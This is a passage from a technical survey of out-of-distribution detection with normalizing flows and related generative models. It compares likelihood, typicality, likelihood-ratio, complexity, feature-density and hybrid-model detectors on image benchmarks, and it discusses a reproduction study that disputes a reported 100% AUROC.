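Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the same gap between density and probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above that of an average sample. Yet practically all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre, the square root of 3,072. An input near the centre has a high density and is still a very strange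 sample. The test therefore compares the likelihood with its usual value:

|average of −log p(x) over the M inputs − Ĥ| > ε

Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To choose ε, one draws many batches of size M from held-out familiar images, computes the left-hand side for each, and takes the 99th percentile. The test needs no unfamiliar data for tuning and no second model.

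The test works on batches, although M can be 1. The random variation of the average shrinks with the square root of M, so if single images vary by 0.6 bits per dimension, averages of 25 vary by 0.12, and a shift of about 1 bit, like that of SVHN, becomes easy to detect. But Kirichenko and colleagues object that a classifier in use rarely receives batches known to be entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detects several of the hard pairs, but they also report failures, and results for the same pair that differ drastically from one type of model to another. The test can't work when the likelihoods of the unfamiliar images fall in the usual range for familiar ones.

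### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, met the paradox in bacterial DNA. They wanted a classifier to notice sequences from unknown bacteria, and a density model of known ones detected them with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which says little about the species. They treat such general statistics as background and divide them out with a second model:

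score(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ has the same architecture as p but is trained on copies of the data in which, in most experiments, 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values have been replaced with random ones. This noise is meant to destroy the meaningful patterns but leave the background statistics intact, so that the background contributes equally to both terms and cancels.

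The ratio scores single inputs but requires a second density model. Ren and colleagues used unfamiliar data to tune it, choosing the replacement rate with NotMNIST letters for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and with greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These tuning sets differ from the final test sets, and the researchers show that simulated unfamiliar data can be used for tuning instead. The large improvement they report over raw likelihood is for autoregressive models, which predict one pixel or letter at a time, not for flows.

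Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid the second model by using an ordinary image compressor. Their score, for which higher means stranger, is

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − c(x)

where c(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits under the flow and 4.0 as a PNG file, and a photograph takes 3.5 and 5.5. The scores are −1.6 and −2.0, so the house number counts as the stranger of the two although it has the higher likelihood. The method scores single inputs, has no parameters to tune and needs no unfamiliar data. It does need a compressor suited to the data, which exists for photographs but not for every kind of measurement.

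Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, explain why a compressor can replace a background model. PNG predicts each pixel from its neighbours, so the file size is roughly the negative log-likelihood under a model that captures only local structure. They then replace the density models with a binary classifier trained to tell the training images from background images. The classifier estimates the density ratio as its odds, P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of "training image". It scores single images and uses no class labels.

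The choice of background mattered a great deal on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues first used cropped and enlarged pieces of the training images, which preserve local structure, and then 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection. For CIFAR-10, both backgrounds detected SVHN with an AUROC of about 98%. On CelebA, the AUROC was 58.3% with the first background and 96.5% with the second, and on CIFAR-100 it was 54.7% and 85.9%. Tiny Images is in effect a broad sample of unfamiliar images, and both CIFAR datasets come from it, so the 85.9% on CIFAR-100 may overstate performance.

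### How these repairs do on flows

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the three repairs on the same Residual Flow, scoring one image at a time. The table gives the AUROC on seven of their ten pairs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
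| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 36.3% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 94.9% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 60.8% | 18.3% | 57.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 77.0% | 97.2% | 88.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 96.9% | 8.7% | 34.1% |

The likelihood ratio, the complexity correction and typicality all work on the best-known failure, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but each is worse than guessing on at least one other pair. With a flow trained on MNIST, raw likelihood detects clothing almost perfectly, while the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction fail. Typicality fails on faces because their likelihoods lie in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range, so they score as more typical than many real CIFAR-10 images. Whether raw likelihood fails also depends on the flow. After training on clothing, Residual Flow detects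 digits, but Real NVP and Glow do not.

A retest by Bomatter and colleagues on a different kind of flow confirms that the fixes are fragile. The complexity correction, which reached 80.0% for CelebA against SVHN in the table above, scored 7.7% on that flow.

### Adding noise to dissimilar images

If house numbers score too high because they have too little entropy, adding noise to them should lower their scores. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers alone. The AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from near zero to almost 100% once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. This can't be used for detection in practice, because it requires knowing beforehand which images are unfamiliar.

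Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses similarity as a guide. A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet computes features for every training image. For a new image, λ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any of the stored ones, and the flow then scores

x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α

With α = 0.4, an image with similarity 0.9 gets noise of 0.04 and one with similarity 0.6 gets 0.16. Kim and Yoon kept α the same for all ten dataset pairs. The method scores images one at a time and needs no further training, but it requires a strong classifier already trained on a large labelled dataset.

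SPEM does far better than the earlier repairs, with AUROCs of 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 98.3% against CelebA. But λ alone, without a flow, scored 99.5% and 98.9%. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise also did slightly better than SPEM on both pairs. The flow in that variant only measures the noise level, which is a function of λ.

Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity alone, and they test it with a deliberately weak similarity measure. They drew λ at random so that it separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 76%, and SPEM raised this to 81.6% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. The flow's likelihood without any noise has an AUROC of 99.7% on that pair, so SPEM did much worse than likelihood alone.

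### Testing the latent code

Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous flow, which replaces the stack of layers with a velocity field. A network computes the direction in which each point should move at each time, and an equation solver follows the path from noise to image or back. The log-determinant becomes an integral along this path. Bomatter and colleagues look at the noise to which an image maps and ignore both the log-determinant and the likelihood.

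If the model is right, the 3,072 coordinates of a familiar image's code should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. This is much stricter than requiring the code to have the usual length. A code whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 has a squared length of exactly 3,072, so its latent density is typical, but its coordinates clearly don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The Signal in the Noise (SITN) method checks codes in two ways. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted coordinates with the standard Gaussian distribution. The second check measures the strength of each frequency in the code and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The result is 1 for independent noise and higher if the code contains patterns. SITN converts each statistic to a rank between 0 and 1 among held-out familiar images and uses the larger rank as the final score.

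SITN scores one input at a time and needs no unfamiliar data. Because the ranks come from familiar images, a user can set the false alarm rate in advance. The table shows the AUROC of each method on the continuous flow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 67.1% |
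| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 7.7% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 88.4% | 99.6% |

SITN is the only method here that never falls below chance, though 67.1% for faces against CIFAR-10 would still make it a poor detector. On CIFAR-10 photographs damaged by effects such as noise, blur and weather, it averaged 85%, compared with 59% for likelihood and 69% for typicality. SITN was weakest on reduced contrast (60%) and fog (64%). It also raises false alarms on familiar images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn these areas into proper noise. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause.

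They shrank the CelebA faces to CIFAR-10's resolution, because enlarging small images leaves a blur that any detector can pick up. This choice matters when comparing detectors across papers. Another method they cite had an AUROC of 99.9% on this pair, which fell to 50.2% once its developers removed the blur.

### Local parts of a continuous flow

An input can also be mostly familiar but strange in one place. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies mispronounced sounds in children's speech, where a single wrong vowel hardly changes the likelihood of a whole sentence. The method runs a pretrained speech-synthesis flow backwards on the recording and follows only the coordinates that belong to one speech sound, using the others as context. To get a local likelihood, it sets the velocities of all other coordinates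 to zero in the formula for the log-determinant.

They also measure the shape of the path. Training encourages the flow to move points in straight lines, so a crooked path may indicate an unfamiliar sound. Their best path score averages the cosine of the angle between the direction travelled so far and the straight line from start to end.

On recordings of 78 children, the local likelihood detected mispronunciations with an AUROC of 64.1%, and the path score with only 51.6%. Comparing each score with its value under a second condition, similar to a likelihood ratio, raised the AUROCs to 66.8% and 73.8%, respectively. A speech recognizer trained to discriminate between sounds reached 91.5%. The method scores each sound separately and needs no mispronounced training examples, but it requires a transcript and a separate program that finds where each sound begins and ends. The speech-synthesis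 model was trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings. Cao and colleagues did not test images, so it is not yet known whether the approach can solve the paradox for flow classifiers.

### Whether class information helps

None of these experiments shows that class labels make a pixel flow's density better at detecting out-of-distribution images, and results from flow classifiers are evidence against it. When Ardizzone et al. and Mackowiak et al. gave the label more weight, detection by density got worse on average, although it improved for some kinds of altered images. FlowGMM was trained on clothing images with class labels and still failed to flag most digits as out-of-distribution.

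The likelihood advantage of a house-number image over a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 1,000 times the information that a ten-class label can carry, so labels are unlikely to remove it directly. They could still help by changing which features the flow learns. So far, though, flows have separated familiar from unfamiliar images when trained against a particular unfamiliar dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by lowering the likelihood of CelebA images, but the separation did not extend to a third dataset.

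Class information does help when it reaches the detector through the features. Kirichenko and colleagues took features from an ImageNet classifier, and Kim and Yoon used one to compute similarities. Both classifiers were trained on labels, and both greatly improved the detection of house numbers. The benefit depends on what the labels describe. Zhang and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns only whether the hundredth pixel of a digit is black. Its features would contain no information about digits, so a detector built on them could not tell a letter or a shoe from a digit.

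## Flows fitted to a softmax network's features and compared with softmax scores

Kirichenko and colleagues got much better OOD detection from a flow when they gave it features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. Several groups have since built detectors on this idea, keeping a softmax network as the classifier and using the flow only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

A network such as a ResNet turns an image into a feature vector h in its penultimate layer, for example 512 numbers, and a final linear layer turns h into one logit per class. After training the classifier, researchers fit a flow by maximum likelihood to the feature vectors of the training images. The detector then flags a new image as out-of-distribution if log p(h) under the flow is below a threshold.

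If the softmax network's weights stay frozen while the flow trains, its predictions don't change, and neither do its accuracy and calibration. This avoids the main drawback of flow classifiers, but the flow no longer contributes to classification, and its density reflects only the information kept in the network's features.

A softmax network provides its own OOD scores with almost no extra computation, so the flow is only worth adding if it detects unfamiliar images better than those scores do.

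### Scores that need no flow

The usual alternatives use either the logits or the features:

- The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar.
- The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and a low sum marks an input as unfamiliar.
- ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and first changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence.
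- ReAct clips the largest 10% of the feature values and then computes the energy score.
- The Mahalanobis distance fits one Gaussian per class to the features, with a shared covariance, and measures how far an input lies from the nearest class mean.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to the closest stored training features.

The energy score keeps information that the softmax function removes. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the same class probabilities as logits of 5, −5 and −5, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy scores are about 10 and 5 respectively, so the second input looks less familiar.

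The OpenOOD benchmark lets researchers compare such scores under the same conditions. It provides trained classifiers, and every detector that works after training uses these same frozen networks (*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, 2026). The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near OOD sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures (photographs of surfaces) and Places365 (photographs of scenes).

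*AOE* (2026) gives results for the maximum softmax probability, the simplest of the scores:

| Trained on | Accuracy | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 80.27% | 77.76% |

An AUROC of 88% still leaves many errors. A softmax score threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 48% of the near OOD images and 32% of the far ones. On CIFAR-100, the far sets are harder than the near ones, so whether a set is near or far doesn't always predict how hard it is for a given network.

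More elaborate scores don't necessarily do better. *BootOOD* (2025) compares several on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.22% accuracy, close to that of the classifier in the table. DICE, which drops the less important weights of the last layer, got 77.6% on near and 85.2% on far OOD sets. A Mahalanobis score that combines several layers got 60.5% and 74.1%, and GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients, got 53.8% and 58.6%.

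### A flow on frozen features

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted a ten-block Glow to the features of three frozen classifiers. They trained one of these, a ResNet-18 with 512-dimensional features, to 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others were pretrained ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 (76.1% accuracy, 2,048 dimensions) and a small transformer, Swin-T (81.5% accuracy, 768 dimensions). Training the flow requires neither class labels nor out-of-distribution images.

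Before fitting the flow, Cook and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length. Without its constant term, the logit of a class with weight vector w is

w·h = |h| × (w·ĥ)

where ĥ is the feature vector scaled to length 1. The direction ĥ determines which classes the image resembles, and the length |h| mostly affects how confident the network is. A very clear photograph of a cat may give an unusually long feature vector. A flow fitted to the raw features could give it a low density for that reason alone, although nothing about it is unfamiliar.

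Normalization raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 96.5% against SVHN and from 57.7% to 85.9% against CIFAR-100. With the ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC by 11 to 32 points on the four OOD sets tested. With the Swin-T, it raised the AUROC by 5 points on Textures but lowered it slightly on two sets of scene photographs, so the benefit depends on the classifier.

Detection also depended on the length of training. As the flow trained on CIFAR-10 features, it assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers as well as to CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first pass through the data to 84.4% after 1,000 passes. The decline began long before the flow's loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images started to rise, so ordinary early stopping would have ended training too late. Cook and colleagues therefore trained every flow for a single pass. They chose this rule by watching the AUROC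 on an OOD test set, so the method's design relied on unfamiliar images even though its training doesn't use them.

Normalization may be partly why long training hurts. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume in the full feature space. A flow can keep raising their likelihood by concentrating density near that surface, without learning any more about which directions are common. The experiments don't test this explanation.

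The table shows the AUROC of each score. The rows for one network all use the same frozen weights.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Max. softmax | Energy | ODIN | ReAct | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 89.0% | – | 99.4% |
| | SVHN | 88.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% | – | 96.1% |
| | Places365 | 88.8% | 92.8% | 95.1% | – | 92.6% |
| | CelebA | 90.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% | – | 93.2% |
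| | CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 87.4% | – | 85.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | 80.5% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| | iNaturalist | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 96.4% | 81.8% |
| | SUN | 81.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| | Places | 80.5% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 72.5% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 81.7% | 78.1% | 67.7% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| | iNaturalist | 89.9% | 85.1% | 71.1% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
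| | SUN | 81.3% | 73.3% | 57.8% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| | Places | 80.3% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 79.3% | 77.0% |

The flow is clearly best on the sets that Cook and colleagues class as far OOD (noise, house numbers and textures). Glow on raw pixels scored 5.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the change from pixels to features accounts for a large improvement.

On near OOD images from CIFAR-100, however, the flow and the maximum softmax probability differ by only 0.07 points. That difference is negligible, since the paper's figures for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN vary between 96.1% and 97.0% from table to table. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 66.8% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 for a ratio of two pixel densities, one from a Glow and the other from a second Glow trained on a large general image collection. Features therefore help on near OOD images too, but the softmax score already gets most of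 that benefit.

With the ResNet-50, the flow did worse than the maximum softmax probability on plants and animals (iNaturalist) and on both sets of scenes (SUN and Places). Both methods averaged 82.8% over the four OOD sets, while ReAct averaged 93.3%. With the Swin-T, the flow had the best average, 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for ReAct. Whether the flow is the best choice therefore depends on the network and the kind of unfamiliar image. Cook and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all existing methods on far OOD data, but they compared it only with scores computed from the network's outputs, not with a Gaussian or nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

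They also examined what makes a classifier suitable for flow-based OOD detection, by fitting flows to the features of 80 pretrained ImageNet networks and testing the flows on Textures. Detection was better for networks that gave images of the same class similar feature vectors (a correlation of 0.72), and worse for networks whose features spread more evenly over the sphere (−0.68). Networks with more evenly spread features also tended to classify better (0.50), so choosing the most accurate classifier may give a worse OOD detector.

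### Training the flow and the classifier together

A classifier and a flow can be trained together so that the features suit both. OpenHybrid, a model from 2020, attached a flow to a classifier's penultimate layer for open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones. Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that it beat earlier methods at that task but did poorly on hard pairs such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

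Their own deep hybrid model (DHM) uses the same layout. A Wide ResNet computes the features h, a linear layer predicts the class, and a flow models the density of h. The training objective has the same form as that of Nalisnick and colleagues' hybrid, with the density of the features in place of the density of the image:

log p(y|x) + λ log p(h)

Cao and Zhang think OpenHybrid failed on hard pairs partly because it used the density of the features, p(h), as if it were the density of the image, p(x). A network can stretch or squeeze space as it maps x to h, so the two densities can differ greatly. To limit this, the DHM applies spectral normalization, which estimates the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if that factor exceeds a limit c. If c is below 1, a residual block changes any distance by a factor between about 1 − c and 1 +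 c. Such a network should roughly preserve volumes, so p(h) should be close to p(x).

The argument becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. For a network with ten blocks and a limit of 0.1, Cao and Zhang calculate that volumes should change by an expected factor of 1.14 if the data vary in three directions, and about 93 if they vary in 100. In their image experiments they set c to 6, although the theory requires values below 1.

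It is also doubtful that p(x) is the right target, because densities over pixels give house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Cao and Zhang partly acknowledge this, warning that a strictly volume-preserving network could merely rotate the pixels, which would make OOD detection impossible.

Cao and Zhang nevertheless report that the DHM reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for the same kind of network without the additions, and had an expected calibration error of 2.2% against 2.4%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 81.3% against 80.5%. Its AUROC was 100% on every OOD set. One of these was CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the plain network's AUROC was 86.8%. Without spectral normalization, the DHM's AUROC on that pair was 95.1% and varied between runs from below 90% to 100%. Cao and Zhang did not release their code.

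### The attempt to reproduce the 100% result

Schlumbom (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, rebuilt the DHM from its published description and searched over the details it leaves open. The table compares Schlumbom's AUROCs with those of Cao and Zhang. The softmax score comes from a separately trained network in Cao and Zhang's columns and from the DHM's own classifier in Schlumbom's.

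| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax, Cao and Zhang | DHM, Cao and Zhang | Softmax, Schlumbom | DHM, Schlumbom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.3% | 100% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 100% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 86.2% | 100% | 80.1% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 100% | 83.3% | 70.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 93.2% | 93.3% |
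| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | – | – | 92.8% | 92.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the flow did better than the softmax score, though it was still far below 100%. On CIFAR-100, it did much worse, although the network's accuracy was a normal 80.65%. Schlumbom suspects that 100 small clusters of features, with few training images each, are harder for the flow to model than ten large ones. On SVHN, the two scores were equal, and both were below the 99.1% that an ordinary Glow on pixels reached against CIFAR-10.

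Even the gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller than it looks. The equal error rate, where a detector wrongly accepts the same share of CIFAR-100 images as it wrongly rejects of CIFAR-10 images, was 17% for the softmax score and 16% for the flow. The flow's advantage comes mostly at other thresholds. For example, it gave 18% of the CIFAR-10 images a higher density than any CIFAR-100 image. Schlumbom also chose the DHM's settings mainly by AUROC on CIFAR-100, which favours the flow over the softmax score.

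Inspection of individual images also showed that the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets share a photograph of a van, which one labels "car" and the other "bus". Any detector must give both copies the same score, so an AUROC of exactly 100% is impossible. That one image could lower the best possible score by only one part in 200 million, too little to show after rounding. But the next closest pairs all match trucks and cars with pickup trucks and buses, and no detector could be expected to rank every such pair correctly. Schlumbom and Frank (2025) published the reproduction and their code in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and also concluded that 100% is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

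### How joint training makes the features collapse

Schlumbom found that Cao and Zhang's weight on the density, λ = 0.06, lowered the accuracy and left the AUROC at about 50%. This happened because the log-determinant penalizes only the flow for squeezing space, so the network that computes the features can raise their density by moving them all closer together.

The Wide ResNet's feature vector has 640 numbers. If the network halves every feature's distance from its mean, a flow that adapts to the change can give every image a density 2⁶⁴⁰ times higher, a log-density gain of about 444 nats. At λ = 0.06, this gain contributes 27 nats to the training objective, more than ten times the 2.3-nat loss from guessing among ten classes. At λ = 0.000375, the value Schlumbom chose for CIFAR-10, it contributes only 0.17 nats.

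The transition between the two regimes is abrupt. In 40-epoch training runs at λ = 0.003594, the DHM had an AUROC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and 94.6% on SVHN. At λ = 0.003672, only 2% higher, the AUROCs were 50.0% and 54.9%, and the flow's average log-determinant rose from 0.12 to 1,113. This increase means the flow is stretching tightly packed features back out to fit its Gaussian. At λ = 0.1, nearly all the features of every image had about the same value, with an average of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

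Cao and Zhang recommend the largest λ that doesn't reduce accuracy. In Schlumbom's tests, accuracy hardly changed below a certain λ, so it was little help in choosing a value. The log-determinant was more useful because it rises suddenly when the collapse occurs, and checking it doesn't require unfamiliar images. As λ falls further below the threshold, detection eventually weakens again because the flow receives too little training signal to model the features.

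Schlumbom divided each feature vector by its largest absolute value. Without some normalization of this kind, detection failed completely. Scaling the features also mattered for Cook and colleagues.

Schlumbom used toy data to check whether p(h) approximates p(x). For two-dimensional points from two interlocking crescents, the DHM's density summed to about 0.4 over the whole input plane, where a proper density would sum to 1. A tighter limit on the weights raised the total to 0.995 but lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 91%. With five concentric rings as classes, tightening the limit, c, from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 94% to 20%.

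Schlumbom also tested the DHM on a practical problem, using photographs of stink bugs from the iNaturalist website. The training classes were four species found in New Zealand, and the unfamiliar classes were two foreign species, including the brown marmorated stink bug, an agricultural pest. The species look very similar, and the DHM detected the foreign ones less well than it did the unfamiliar images in the standard benchmarks.

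A frozen classifier can't collapse in this way, because the flow doesn't influence its features. FlowEneDet, a 2023 detector for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), also leaves the trained network unchanged. It fits a small flow to energy scores computed from the network's logits, to flag both misclassified pixels and objects of unknown classes.

### Whether a Gaussian would do as well

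A Gaussian is itself a simple flow, in which a linear map turns the features into a standard Gaussian with the same log-determinant for every input. A deep flow can also fit curved or irregular shapes in feature space. Measuring the benefit of this requires fitting both models to the features of the same frozen classifier, which also keeps the accuracy equal.

*Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) fits a flow to a softmax network's features and compares it with softmax scores. The flow extends a Gaussian with nonlinear layers and is unrelated to the Residual Flow of Chen and colleagues. The table lists its result with the others for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

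| Work | Classifier | Softmax | Gaussian | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Residual Flow* | Frozen | – | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Cook and colleagues | Frozen | 88.6% | – | 96.1% |
| Schlumbom | Trained with the flow | 94.7% | – | 97.4% |
| Cao and Zhang | Separate networks | 92.3% | – | 100% |

Only the two comparisons with frozen classifiers isolate the effect of the score. Schlumbom computes the scores from a single network, so accuracy is the same for each, but the flow influenced the features that the softmax score uses. Cao and Zhang compare networks that differ in training, weights and, slightly, accuracy.

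The flow's AUROC was 2.3 points higher than the Gaussian's. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images, the Gaussian rejected 85.8% of the house numbers and the flow 94.9%, so the flow let through about a third as many. With Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images, the Gaussian's AUROC was 96.6% and the flow's was 98.5%. The flow did improve detection, but both methods used unfamiliar images to tune their settings, and a flow has more settings that can benefit.

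Most of the improvement over softmax confidence may come from measuring density in feature space, whichever model is used to do it. The Gaussian's 96.6% is about the same as the 96.1% that Cook and colleagues got from a deep flow, although the networks differ. Their other results also suggest that detection doesn't depend mainly on an accurate density. They got the best detection from flows that had barely begun to fit the data. On house numbers, Glow (97.0%) and Chen and colleagues' Residual Flow (96.9%) scored almost the same, and Real NVP scored 92.1%. On CIFAR-100, the order changed, and Residual Flow, the best density model of the three, was the worst detector at 80.3%.

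*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* gives more weight to the density model's quality. It argues that, with a good enough estimator, likelihood fails on images because of properties of image space, not because the score itself is flawed. Its estimator is a diffusion model converted into a continuous flow.

On harder benchmarks, however, a plain Gaussian is often a poor detector. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for the OOD sets that OpenOOD pairs with ImageNet. These results appear to be false positive rates, because they are highest on the sets known to be hardest. The false positive rate here is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

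| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 54.8% | 34.0% |
| ODIN | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.1% | 61.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance does much worse than softmax confidence on both kinds of data. Its 96.6% on house numbers, with settings tuned on unfamiliar images, is therefore a poor guide to how a Gaussian would do on other data. Temperature scaling hardly changes detection, so better calibrated probabilities don't by themselves make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

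Researchers have tried to improve the Gaussian without using a flow. *COMBOOD* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the nearest neighbour, which makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) starts from a mixture of Gaussians and trains an energy-based model to correct it where it fits badly. An energy-based model gives a density only up to an unknown constant, but that is enough to rank inputs, so an OOD detector doesn't need the exact density that is a flow's main advantage.

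The most useful missing experiment would fit a Gaussian and a flow to the same normalized features. Dividing each feature vector by its length raised the AUROC of Cook and colleagues' ResNet-50 flow on Textures from 87.0% to 98.2%, much more than the 2.3 points that separated a flow from a Gaussian in the 2020 comparison. Normalization might improve a Gaussian just as much, so without this experiment it is unclear how much of the flow's lead over the softmax scores on far OOD images comes from the flow and how much from the normalization.

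## Diffusion and autoregressive models used as generative classifiers

Flow classifiers on photographs sacrificed classification accuracy, density estimation or both. The cause may be generative classification itself, because the label accounts for only a few of the thousands of bits in an image, or it may be that invertible networks model images poorly. Fetaya and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a coupling flow trained by plain maximum likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues kept that objective but replaced the flow with a score-based diffusion model, and reached 95.04%.

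### A likelihood from a differential equation

A diffusion model is based on a process that gradually mixes an image with noise until, at time T, only Gaussian noise is left. For each time t, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images with respect to the pixels. The score points towards more probable images, so the model can use it to remove a little noise. The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and taking many such steps.

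The noising process is random, but an ordinary differential equation without any randomness gives the noisy images the same distribution at every time:

dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

The term f describes how the process shrinks the image, g sets how fast it adds noise, and s is the network's score. Solving the equation forwards from an image gives a single endpoint x(T), and solving it backwards from x(T) recovers the image. The map is therefore invertible, and a diffusion model used in this way is a continuous normalizing flow.

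Its log-determinant is a sum over tiny steps. In a short time dt, a point x moves to x + v dt, and the Jacobian of this step is I + J dt, where J holds the derivatives of v. Residual Flow computes the log-determinant of such a matrix as a series, and as dt shrinks only the first term, tr(J) dt, matters. Adding up the steps gives

log p(x) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ tr J(x(t), t) dt

For example, if v = −x for a single number x and T = ln 2, every point ends at half its starting value. The trace is −1 throughout, so its integral is ln ½ ≈ −0.693, the log-determinant of halving.

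The network for s doesn't need to keep the Jacobian triangular, so it can have any architecture that denoises well. The likelihood is exact in principle, but in practice it contains numerical solver error, and implementations usually estimate the trace with random vectors.

To classify, Zimmermann and colleagues give the label to the score network as an extra input, solve the equation once per class and choose the class with the highest likelihood. The label changes the velocity, so the log-determinants differ between classes and don't cancel. They decided against training a separate model for each class because this made training unstable and led to overfitting.

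### Accuracy without a label weight

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, plain maximum likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow, split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 89.73% | 5.25 |
| PixelCNN++, plain maximum likelihood | 25.48% | 3.05 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 3.11 |
| Wide ResNet (softmax) | 95.42% | – |

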